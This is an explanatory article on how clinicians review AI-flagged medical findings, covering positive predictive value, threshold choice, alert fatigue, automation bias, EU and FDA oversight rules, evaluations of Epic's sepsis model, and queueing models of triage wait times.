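# Human review of AI-flagged clinical findings: reviewer workload, alert fatigue and patient safety

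## How a flagged finding reaches a human reviewer

Hospitals and research programmes run software over scans, written reports and health records to find patients who may have a particular condition. The software flags a patient, scan or report for human review. A reviewer, usually a clinician but in research often a trained coordinator, then decides whether the flag is correct and what should follow. This arrangement is commonly called "human in the loop", meaning that a person must confirm or reject the output before it takes effect. *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) describes clinicians in this role as validating, refining or overriding what an algorithm recommends. In an issue brief, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls the clinician the "final filter" and warns that the whole design depends on people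 reviewing consistently, which they do not always do.

The same process of flagging and review serves different purposes. In ordinary care, a flag may lead to treatment within the hour. A registry, an organised list of patients with a given condition kept for follow-up or research, uses flags to find people to enrol. A biobank, which collects samples, scans and health data from many participants for research, may use flags to look for incidental findings, which are possible abnormalities on a scan or test done for another purpose.

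### One aneurysm, step by step

A man might have a CT scan for a suspected kidney stone. The radiologist finds the stone and also notes, near the end of the report, that the abdominal aorta, the large artery that runs through the belly, is wider than it should be. This is an aneurysm, which can grow for years without symptoms and then rupture. The doctor who ordered the scan treats the stone, but nobody arranges follow-up for the aorta.

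Overnight, the hospital's software processes the text of the day's radiology reports and scores each one for how likely it is to describe an aneurysm. It flags any report that scores above a threshold set by the hospital. If the threshold is 0.5, the software flags a report that scores 0.83 but not one that scores 0.49, and no one sees the unflagged report's score.

Gitau (2026) explains in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that classification models compute a probability for each possible answer, but in deployment the reviewer often sees only the most probable one. In Gitau's example from bone marrow samples, a model rates a cell 52% likely to be a plasma cell and 48% likely to be something else, but the pathologist sees only "plasma cell". Showing the score would help if it were well calibrated, meaning that answers scored at 70% are right about 70% of the time, but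 modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. Gitau would rather have the model abstain on uncertain cases and pass them to an expert, which adds a third output besides flagging a finding or not flagging it.

A flag may go into a work queue, which is a list of flagged cases that reviewers go through, or it may be sent to a clinician as a message, called an alert. An alert is interruptive if the clinician cannot carry on working without answering it. A queue suits an aneurysm that somebody should check within a few weeks, but not a suspected bleed in the brain.

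The reviewer opens the record and checks whether the sentence in the report affirms an aneurysm or rules one out, whether it is about the patient or his father, and whether a surgeon has already repaired the artery. The reviewer may then confirm the flag, reject it, or defer the decision until an older scan arrives for comparison. Dismissing an alert without taking the suggested action is called an override. An override is appropriate if the flag was wrong or the action unnecessary, and inappropriate if the patient needed the action.

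Even a correct flag that a reviewer has confirmed doesn't help the patient unless someone follows it up. Someone has to phone him, book the next scan and, if the artery is wide enough, refer him to a surgeon. In a research programme, a coordinator adds him to the registry or invites him to join a study.

### Correct and wrong flags, correct and wrong silence

Every report the software processes falls into one of four groups. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 reports, 20 of which describe an aneurysm.

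| | Aneurysm in the report (20) | No aneurysm in the report (980) |
|---|---|---|
| Flag (30) | 18 correct flags | 12 wrong flags |
| No flag (970) | 2 wrong silences | 968 correct silences |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the finding whom the system flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the finding whom the system does not flag, here 968 of 980, or about 99%. Prevalence is the share of screened patients who have the finding, here 2%.

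The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are correct, describes the reviewer's daily work better than any of these. Here it is 18 of 30, or 60%, and it falls as the finding becomes rarer, even if the software performs as before. Its inverse is the number of flags the reviewer checks for each correct one, here about 1.7.

The reviewer sees only the flagged reports, in the top row of the table. The two reports that the AI wrongly left unflagged look just like the 968 it correctly left unflagged, so the hospital will learn of them only if somebody checks a sample of unflagged reports or if one of the two patients comes back with a rupture.

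The table also depends on knowing the right answer. Software that works from report text cannot find an aneurysm that the radiologist never wrote down, so a "correct silence" about the report may be a missed finding in the patient. Experts also disagree about borderline cases. Gitau points out that experienced haematologists can classify the same cell differently, so an accuracy of 94% measures agreement with a professional standard that is itself open to interpretation. Such disagreement hardly matters for a large aneurysm, but it matters a good deal for an aorta one millimetre over the cut-off.

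### When the reviewer sees the output

In *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, Kocak and Cuocolo (2026) sort the ways of combining radiologists and software by how much the software does on its own. Sorting them by when the output appears is probably more useful for understanding the reviewer's state of mind.

A radiologist can learn of a flag before looking at the scan. Triage software screens incoming scans and moves suspicious ones up the list, which can shorten the wait for a report. In one hospital deployment that Kocak and Cuocolo cite, the mean time to a report fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes for scans that showed a clot in the arteries of the lung. In a simulation with chest X-rays, the average for collapsed lungs fell further, from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes. But the longest waits could increase unless the hospital added safeguards, presumably because other scans keep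 overtaking one that the software wrongly ranks low.

With concurrent support, the software shows marks and scores on the image while the radiologist reads it. This can raise sensitivity and helps less experienced readers. It also changes where radiologists look, and those who start from the software's marks may anchor on them and search the rest of the image differently.

A third option is to withhold the AI output until the radiologist has made an independent judgement. Kocak and Cuocolo expect this order to reduce over-reliance on the AI but take longer. They describe a breast-screening programme in which two people read every mammogram as usual, and an arbitrator reviewed any case that the software had flagged but both readers had judged normal. The programme found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women, with few additional recalls. A similar design compares the radiologist's finished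 report with an image detector's output and sends an alert only where the two differ.

In the last arrangement, the reviewer sees only flagged cases, as in the search for aneurysms in reports. The counterpart in radiology would be software that finalises normal scans without review and leaves the uncertain and positive ones to radiologists, who would also audit a sample of the normal ones. This arrangement saves the most work but gives the least protection when the software fails to flag a finding. A radiologist had looked at the scan of the man with the kidney stone once, but if a biobank participant's scan goes straight to the software, a radiologist may never have seen it.

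Software and a person can share the role of second reader. In a simulation on more than 280,000 mammography examinations, the software's reading counted as the second when it agreed with the first reader, and a second person read the case when it disagreed. This cut human second readings by up to 87%.

### Ignoring correct flags and accepting wrong ones

Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians respond less appropriately to alerts because they receive too many, or too many irrelevant ones. A clinician who has dismissed many wrong flags in a row may also dismiss a correct one.

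A commission error is acting on a wrong flag. For example, a coordinator might confirm an aneurysm from a sentence that ruled one out, and the patient then gets an alarming phone call and an unnecessary scan.

An omission error occurs when a reviewer misses a finding because the system did not flag it. A radiologist who expects the system to mark every lung nodule examines an unmarked lung less carefully.

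Commission and omission errors stem from automation bias and automation complacency. Automation bias means giving an automated suggestion more weight than the evidence supports, and automation complacency means checking a system less because it usually works. According to AHRQ, the bias grows under time pressure and heavy workload, and complacency is especially likely with highly reliable systems. Yet a heavy workload is often the reason for buying the software, and more reliable software gives reviewers fewer errors to practise on.

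Too little trust also does harm. Kocak and Cuocolo illustrate each extreme with a case. One radiologist, after bad experiences with the software, dismisses a correct flag for a small clot in the lung. Another accepts a flag for a collapsed lung on one side and overlooks an abnormality on the other. Both patients leave with an undiagnosed condition. Telling radiologists in general to be more or less sceptical would therefore mostly replace one kind of error with the other. Their trust has to match how reliable the tool is for the particular task and group of patients.

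The same reviewer can both distrust a tool and rely on it too much. Kocak and Cuocolo note that an expert may start out distrusting a tool and gradually become over-reliant as it becomes familiar. The two problems can also occur within the same hour. Software with a low threshold raises many wrong flags and seldom misses anything, so its reviewers soon learn to dismiss flags and to treat the absence of a flag as an all-clear. Both habits are reasonable responses to a fairly accurate impression of the tool, but they lead reviewers to reject correct flags and to make omission errors when the software does miss something.

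### Why the law wants a person there

Kocak and Cuocolo make a clinical case for human review. They argue that people err mostly through fatigue, distraction and slips of perception, while software errs mostly when it meets unfamiliar data or lacks context, so each can catch some of what the other misses. Liability is another reason for human review, because it stays with the clinician as long as the clinician makes the final decision. Regulators have also given reasons.

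The European Union's AI Act treats diagnostic AI as high-risk, as Gitau notes. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Article calls automation bias. A further rule requires two people to verify a result separately, but it covers only remote biometric identification, so a clinical flag needs no second reviewer under this rule.

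Most of these duties fall on the company that supplies the software, the "provider". The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that Article 26(2) requires the hospital, as "deployer", to ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds this division unbalanced because the focus on providers does not adequately address design and the context of use as causes of the bias, and a duty to enable awareness is difficult to enforce. This objection seems right, since a reviewer can understand automation bias and still have only ninety seconds per case, and Article 14 sets neither a minimum time per flag nor a maximum number of flags.

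In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of an "illusion of human control" in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. They propose judging oversight by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. In their worked example, software flags possible bleeding on head CT scans. They class the clinicians who check the flags as users of the tool, and the overseers are a senior radiologist who audits decisions and a safety officer who watches for declining performance. Elsewhere they accept a radiologist correcting a single AI-generated report as one layer of oversight, but they argue for at least two more, one to monitor performance across many cases and one to enforce the rules.

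The duty in Article 14 does not yet apply to medical software. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products under existing safety law, including medical devices. Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, follow the rules from 2 December 2027. Under the original schedule, everything would have applied by August 2027. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The legislators also softened the duty to train staff in AI, which now requires measures to support sufficient knowledge rather than ensure it. The Commission can now limit particular requirements where product law already protects people equally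 well, so how Article 14 will apply to medical devices is not entirely settled.

In the US, software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device partly because a human can check its recommendations. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dated 29 January 2026, explains the four conditions for exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work on medical information such as notes and test results, must support a health professional's decision, and must let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

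Software that measures the aorta on a CT scan fails the first condition and is a device. Software that processes the radiologist's report may meet that condition, since the FDA guidance, reproduced in full in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), gives radiology reports as an example of medical information. Whether such software is a device then depends on the details, as three of the FDA's examples show. A tool that takes findings of low bone density and small fractures from a report and lists options for follow-up can be exempt. A similar tool for follow-up after mammography is a device if its maker does not adequately disclose the input information, the composition of the training and test data, and the variables that drove the result. A tool that uses a stroke patient's report to indicate whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre is also a device, partly because the decision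 is urgent.

The FDA considers urgency because of automation bias, which it says leads to errors of commission and omission. The bias increases when clinicians have no time to consider other information, so a clinician responding to a sepsis alarm does not count as an independent check, and the alarm is classed as a medical device. The law firm Covington observes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency still has not defined when a decision is "time-critical". A flag for an aneurysm so large that the patient needs surgery within days could be classed either way.

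## How rarity and thresholds set the number of flags

Before a hospital switches the software on, it can estimate how many flags its reviewers will face. To do this, the hospital needs the number of patients or reports the software will screen each day, the prevalence of the finding among them, and the software's sensitivity and specificity.

Flags per day = screened × [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

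In the brackets, sensitivity × prevalence gives the correct flags, and the other product gives the wrong ones. The same terms give the PPV:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Reviews per true finding = 1 ÷ PPV

Suppose that only 2 of the 1,000 reports in the earlier invented example describe an aneurysm, instead of 20. The same software would raise about 2 correct flags and still raise 12 wrong ones. The reviewer would have about half as many flags to check, but would have to check about eight to find each aneurysm, instead of 1.7.

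When a finding is rare, almost everyone screened is free of it, so the workload depends mostly on specificity. At a prevalence of 1%, raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% adds one flag per 1,000 reports, while raising specificity from 96% to 98% removes about 20.

### A text model for aneurysms

*Centralized Digital Surveillance for Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Detection, Longitudinal Tracking, and Management* (Ryer, Salzler and colleagues, 2026) gives test results for a model that identifies aneurysms from radiology reports. Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, built the model for its aneurysm follow-up programme. The test set held 99 imaging studies, 71 of them positive. The model flagged 64 of the 71 positive studies and one of the 28 negative studies, which gives a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.96 and a PPV of 0.98.

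At that PPV, a reviewer would hardly ever see a wrong flag. But 72% of the test studies were positive, whereas Ryer and colleagues put the prevalence of aneurysms in recent cohorts at 0.5% to 1.5%. At 1%, ten of every 1,000 reports would describe an aneurysm. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the model would flag nine of them and about 40 of the others. The PPV would drop to about 0.19, so reviewers would check roughly five flags for each true finding. They would check about ten at a prevalence of 0.5% and about four at 1.5%.

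These figures are uncertain because the specificity was estimated from 28 studies. One more wrong flag among them would have raised the estimate from about five reviews per true finding to about nine. The 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 0.82 to 0.99, which at 1% prevalence corresponds to a range of 21 to two reviews per true finding.

The test studies also came from reports that the programme had already picked up or ruled on, rather than from a consecutive sample, so they included many borderline cases and few reports that didn't mention an aneurysm. Specificity may well be higher across all reports, since a keyword-based model is unlikely to flag a knee X-ray. But the test could not include aneurysms that the programme never picked up, so the measured sensitivity may be too high. Ryer and colleagues do not assume that the error runs in either direction and call for a test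 on consecutive scans.

### What a lower threshold costs

Sensitivity and specificity both change when the hospital moves the threshold. The table uses invented numbers for 10,000 reports, 100 of which describe an aneurysm. The middle row has the sensitivity and specificity of the Geisinger test.

| Threshold | Aneurysms flagged | Aneurysms missed | Wrong flags | Total reviews | PPV | Reviews per true finding |
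|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 120 | 58% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 396 | 486 | 19% | 5.4 |
| 0.2 | 98 | 2 | 1,485 | 1,583 | 6% | 16.2 |

The last column understates how many reviews each extra finding takes because it averages over easy and hard cases. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 finds 20 more aneurysms but adds 366 reviews, or about 18 per extra aneurysm. Lowering it again to 0.2 finds another eight but adds 1,097 reviews, or about 137 per extra aneurysm. Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on how long each one takes and what happens to a patient whose aneurysm is missed.

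Breast screening offers a real example of this rise in reviews per additional finding, although there the extra flags came from adding software rather than from moving a threshold. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram and sent 1,403 cases, including 105 cancers, to a consensus meeting. Adding the software as a third reader raised the totals to 2,264 cases and 115 cancers. The radiologists' own selections required about 13 discussions per cancer, while the additional ones required 86. Nine of the ten extra cancers were invasive, so a screening programme may well consider the extra work worthwhile, but it has to find the staff for 861 more discussions.

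Claims about how much work a product saves mean little unless the threshold is given. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, lists reductions in reading workload ranging from about 38% to 63%. The review does not average them, because the saving depends on the chosen threshold.

### The accuracy paradox

Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the software classifies correctly. Even when software has high accuracy, most of its flags can be wrong, and its users then come to think of it as inaccurate. Radiologists call this the accuracy paradox.

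*Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital that tried software that detects blocked large arteries in the brains of patients with suspected stroke. In four weeks, 48 patients were scanned and two had a blockage. The software caught both, and its specificity was 92%, but its PPV was only 33%, so four of its six flags were wrong. The manufacturer had reported a PPV of 95% to 98%, but 45% to 62% of the patients in that data had a blockage, compared with 4% at the hospital. The radiologists considered the tool inaccurate, and the hospital withdrew it.

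Prevalence explains most of that gap. With the hospital's sensitivity and specificity but the manufacturer's share of blockages, the formula gives a PPV of 91% to 95%. Two positive cases are too few to establish the sensitivity, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that.

Scaringi and colleagues attribute the radiologists' verdict to a cognitive bias. That seems a little unfair, because two out of three flags were wrong and radiologists see flags one at a time. Overall accuracy is the more misleading figure here, because software that never flagged anyone would have been right about 46 of the 48 patients (96%) but would have missed both strokes.

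When a finding is rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the tool is accurate. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, gives the example of an authorised product for detecting unsuspected clots in the arteries of the lung, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. At a hospital where 3% of scans show such a clot, 63% of the product's flags are false alarms.

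Radiologists who read head scans remotely for a national network expressed similar frustration with their bleed detector in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026). Only 12 of 65 agreed that its false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable. Only 21 agreed that it correctly identified most bleeds, a question about sensitivity. False alarms may have influenced those answers too, but the radiologists may also have been right, since the survey did not measure the tool's performance.

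Scaringi and colleagues recommend telling reviewers in advance what share of flags will be correct at their own hospital. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, likewise ranks predictive values at the relevant prevalence above overall accuracy when a department tests a tool. This information gives reviewers realistic expectations but does not reduce the number of wrong flags.

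### Flag volumes at Northwestern

Northwestern Medicine, an 11-hospital system in the US, uses software to search radiology reports for follow-up recommendations that the ordering doctor might overlook. In its first year, the software screened more than 460,000 imaging studies and flagged 23,000 of them, or 5%, for follow-up of a lung finding, according to *Using AI to solve one of health care's most enduring problems* (Medical Xpress, 2022), which the hospital system supplied. That is about 63 flags a day, although the article gives 68.

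The article treats every flag as a finding and gives no PPV, which can't be calculated from the number of flags alone. If the Geisinger model screened 460,000 reports at 1% prevalence with its test-set sensitivity and specificity, it would raise about 22,400 flags, nearly as many as Northwestern's, and only about 4,100 would be correct. The proportion of correct flags is probably much higher at Northwestern, since recommendations for lung follow-up are far more common than aneurysms. Still, at Northwestern's volume, each percentage point of specificity lost would add about 4,400 false flags a year, or 12 a day.

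### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors try to treat within hours. In 2018, Epic, a large US supplier of health record software, released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of this model on close to 40,000 hospitalisations. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, so random guessing would give 50%. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUC of 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported. Part of the difference arose because the researchers excluded scores calculated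 after a clinician had intervened. The model alerted on nearly one in five patients but caught only a third of those with sepsis.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. Three independent evaluations appeared in 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues) compared both versions over 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues) ran the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, without sending alerts to clinicians. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues), a preprint, tested the second version without local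 training on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, near Boston.

| Evaluation | Version | Sensitivity | PPV per patient encounter | Reviews per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 33% | 12% | 8 |
| Wong and colleagues | 1 | 60% | 7–14% | 7–14 |
| Wong and colleagues | 2, locally trained | 60% | 13–26% | 4–8 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, locally trained | 82% | 11% | 9 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, not locally trained | 62% | 14.5% | 7 |

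The studies define sepsis differently, so the safest comparison is within the study by Wong and colleagues, where the second version had roughly twice the PPV of the first at equal sensitivity. The version tested also matters when interpreting a pooled analysis by researchers at Northwell Health, which found an average AUC of only 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that most of the pooled studies had tested its first-generation models. That is a fair defence of the second version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first in August 2025.

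Most of the newer model's flags are still wrong. Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which its PPV exceeded 50%, and at their best-balanced threshold it flagged 21% of all encounters. The number of correct flags also depends on how sepsis is defined. The PPV fell from 11.4% to 6.8% and 5.9% under two other standard definitions, which fewer patients meet.

Counting patients also understates the workload if the software can alert repeatedly on the same patient. Wong and colleagues calculated that a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. At Tufts, the PPV was 14.5% per patient but 4% per prediction, or 24 wrong alerts for every correct one. A work queue that lists each patient once comes closer to the per-patient figure, while a message that interrupts at each high score comes closer to the per-prediction figure.

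A rarer finding does not always have a lower PPV, because specificity can also differ between groups of patients. Among the four health systems, Michigan had more than twice MetroHealth's rate of sepsis, 4.1% against 1.8%, but a lower PPV, 13% against 20%, because its specificity was 83%, compared with 96% at MetroHealth, in Cleveland. At Tufts, sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34, yet the PPV was 14% in the older group and 23% in the younger, because many older patients without sepsis also scored high. Sensitivity can change with the kind of patient too, although Ryer and colleagues describe both measures as intrinsic properties of a test, independent of prevalence. Treating them as fixed works for the arithmetic, but a hospital needs to measure them locally as well as adjust for prevalence.

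### Drift and new scanners

The number of flags can also change even if the software and its threshold stay the same. Performance may drift over time, and *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* attributes this drift to changes in patient population, imaging hardware, diagnostic criteria and reporting standards.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model at a fixed threshold, with at most one per patient per day. Between the third week before the hospitals' first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of inpatients fell by 35% as hospitals cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The remaining patients were sicker, so many of the additional alerts may have been correct, but the study did not measure accuracy.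 Even so, nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020.

A new scanner can have a similar effect because its images differ in contrast or noise from those used to train the software. The scores shift, so a fixed threshold flags a different share of healthy patients. If specificity fell from 96% to 92% in the example of 10,000 scans, wrong flags would double from 396 to 792, while the number of aneurysms would stay the same. A new scanner does not affect a text model, but a new report template could shift its scores in much the same way.

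*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* tested one algorithm on images from three types of machine. Giving each type its own threshold cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. Even then, the software would have sent at least twice as many cases to the consensus conference as the screening programme's radiologists did. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system also needed a new threshold when 12 screening sites in the British National Health Service tried it on live cases, because the data from those cases differed from the data used to set the original threshold.

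Drift can lower scores as well as raise them. Nurses notice a sharp rise in alerts within days, but few reviewers will complain about a shorter queue, even if it is shorter because the software has begun to miss patients. A hospital that tracks flags per 1,000 patients screened can notice a change in either direction, but it has to check records to learn whether the software or the patients have changed.

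## When flags arrive faster than reviewers can check them

Once a hospital knows how many flags to expect, it can estimate whether its reviewers will keep up. Comparing the number of flags per day with the number reviewers can check in a day gives too optimistic an answer, because flags arrive irregularly. A reviewer who is idle for half an hour in the morning cannot use that time to check flags that arrive together that afternoon. The hospital can use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to estimate how long flags will wait as a result.

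### The simplest queue

The arrival rate, written λ, is the average number of flags that arrive per hour. The service rate, μ, is the number one reviewer can check per hour when there is always another flag waiting. Their ratio, λ/μ, is the utilisation, or the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. For the simplest queue,

Mean time from arrival to completed review = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

The time therefore depends on the reviewer's spare capacity, μ − λ. If each review takes 10 minutes on average, μ is 6 reviews an hour.

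| Flags per hour (λ) | Utilisation | Mean time to completed review |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour |
| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours |
| 5.7 | 95% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 6 or more | 100% | no limit |

Going from 5 to 5.7 flags an hour adds 14% to the work but more than triples the time flags wait for review. Above the reviewers' capacity of about 6 flags an hour, the backlog keeps growing. At 6.5 flags an hour, it grows by about 20 flags in a 40-hour week, until reviewers hurry or the oldest flags go unread.

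*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023), a paper by FDA researchers on radiologists' reading lists, starts from this same queue. The probability that exactly n cases are in the system is (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, where ρ is the utilisation, so the average number is ρ ÷ (1 − ρ). By Little's law, which holds for almost any stable queue, this average equals the arrival rate, λ, multiplied by the mean time each case spends in the system. Dividing by λ gives the formula above. At 5 flags an hour the system holds an average of five flags, and at 5.7 it holds 19.

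The formula assumes one reviewer who takes flags in order of arrival, flags that arrive independently at a constant average rate, and review times that follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly 10 minutes instead, the mean time at 5 flags an hour would be 35 minutes rather than an hour, although the backlog would still grow without limit if flags arrived faster than the reviewer could check them. The formula also assumes that the queue has run long enough to settle. At 95% utilisation that takes many shifts, so if a reviewer starts Monday with an empty list, the mean time will not reach 3 hours 20 minutes that day.

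The arrival rate is not constant over a whole day. In the emergency department studied in *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, demand for chest X-rays peaked between 8 am and 4 pm and was lowest between midnight and 7 am. A hospital can account for this by calculating the daytime and night-time queues separately.

The choice of threshold can determine whether a queue is stable. Suppose the 10,000 reports in the earlier threshold example arrive over 100 working hours. At a threshold of 0.5, reviewers receive 4.9 flags an hour, and one reviewer can clear them in a mean time of 53 minutes. At 0.2, they receive 15.8 an hour, and the hospital needs at least three reviewers to keep up. The lower threshold finds eight more aneurysms.

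### Moving flagged scans to the front

When triage software flags a scan, that patient moves ahead of others on the radiologist's list. The flag adds no cases, because the radiologist has to read every scan anyway, but a false flag puts a patient without the disease ahead of people who may have it.

Thompson and colleagues model a radiologist who stops whatever they are reading when a flagged scan arrives and resumes it afterwards. Flagged scans then wait only for other flagged scans. If ρ₊ is the utilisation due to flagged scans alone and ρ is the total, and all scans take equally long to read on average, the mean times in the system are:

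Flagged: (1/μ) ÷ (1 − ρ₊)

Unflagged: (1/μ) ÷ [(1 − ρ₊)(1 − ρ)]

Their example has one radiologist, 10 minutes per scan, a utilisation of 80%, a prevalence of 10%, a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%. Subtracting the 10 minutes of reading from the formulas gives these mean waits:

| Patients | Wait without software | Wait with software |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 minutes | 2 minutes |
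| Not flagged | 40 minutes | 49 minutes |
| All patients with the disease | 40 minutes | 4 minutes |
| All patients | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |

Patients with the disease wait about 36 minutes less on average. Thompson and colleagues show the same figure in their summary chart, although their text puts the saving in a similar clinic at about an hour. The average wait across all patients does not change, because the radiologist reads no faster. Unflagged patients therefore wait longer, including the 5% of patients with the disease whom the software misses, whose wait grows by nine minutes.

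About half of the flags in this example are false. With perfect specificity, unflagged patients would wait 44 minutes, so false flags account for about five of their nine extra minutes.

Triage software changes waiting times little in a quiet clinic. At a utilisation of 30%, by the formulas, patients with the disease are seen about three minutes sooner and unflagged patients wait less than one minute longer. The peer-reviewed version of the work, *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2024), concludes that triage software saves the most time in busy, short-staffed settings. Unflagged patients are also delayed most in those settings.

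Lowering a triage tool's threshold helps only up to a point. At first, most of the additional flags are correct and the tool saves more time. As the threshold drops further, false flags fill the front of the list and correct ones have to wait behind them. If the software flagged every scan, the list would return to order of arrival and the tool would save no time.

### Urgent conditions that no tool looks for

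The example has one disease and one tool. A real list also contains patients with other urgent conditions, and the software classifies a scan that shows one of these as negative. FDA researchers Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) extended the model to such lists in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*. The FDA had by then cleared more than 87 triage tools, most of them for a single condition.

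A simulation modelled one radiologist who took 30 minutes to read each brain scan and was busy 80% of the time. In the first scenario, a tool looked for blocked large arteries, while other patients had a subdural haemorrhage, a bleed between the brain and the skull, for which there was no tool. Patients with a blockage saved the most time when the tool wrongly flagged about 20% of scans without a blockage. At that setting, patients with a subdural haemorrhage waited up to 15 minutes longer than they would have without the tool. With still more false flags, patients with a blockage saved less time, and the delay for those with a haemorrhage grew to about 50 minutes.

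Adding a second tool for subdural haemorrhage turned that delay into a time saving and hardly affected patients with a blocked artery. But when the researchers included patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed over the surface of the brain, these patients went to the back of the list and waited considerably longer. The subdural tool processed the same type of scan, so its false flags sometimes moved one of these patients forward. With enough false flags, their average delay became a time saving.

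A department can also rank flags by urgency, so that a suspected blocked artery goes ahead of a suspected subdural haemorrhage. In the simulation, ranking saved more time for the first group and less for the second, and made no real difference to patients with conditions that no AI tool covered. Both the time savings and the delays were about 1.25 times as large when the radiologist broke off to read a flagged scan as when the radiologist finished the current one first.

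These delays come from a model, and Mastrianni and colleagues had no clinical data to check the version with several tools. Some patients must wait longer if the radiologist reads at the same speed, but clinical data are needed to establish how much longer. Delays would probably be smaller in a department with several radiologists than in the simulated one.

### What hospitals measured

Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) tested the simpler model, with one disease and one tool, against real data in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*. They studied CT scans for suspected lung clots at a University of Chicago hospital before and after it introduced a triage tool. For patients who had a clot, they measured turnaround time from the end of the scan to the first preliminary report.

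| | Before | After | Saving (95% confidence interval) | Saving the model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours | 68.9 minutes | 46.7 minutes | 22.2 minutes (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 minutes |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 minutes | 42.0 minutes | 2.8 minutes (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 minutes |

Queueing theory would predict this difference between the two periods. During work hours, these radiologists received a new examination of any type every 2.2 minutes on average, compared with every 3.2 minutes at other times, so flagged scans had a longer queue to jump.

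The measured time savings are less certain than the agreement suggests. The researchers excluded 5,327 of 16,579 scans, nearly a third, because staff had entered a scan completion time later than the time of the report. The period after the tool's introduction ran from about December 2019 to April 2022, so it coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic, which may also have changed waiting times. The study measured only patients with a clot, so it cannot show which other patients waited longer as a result. Mastrianni and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had quantified that delay.

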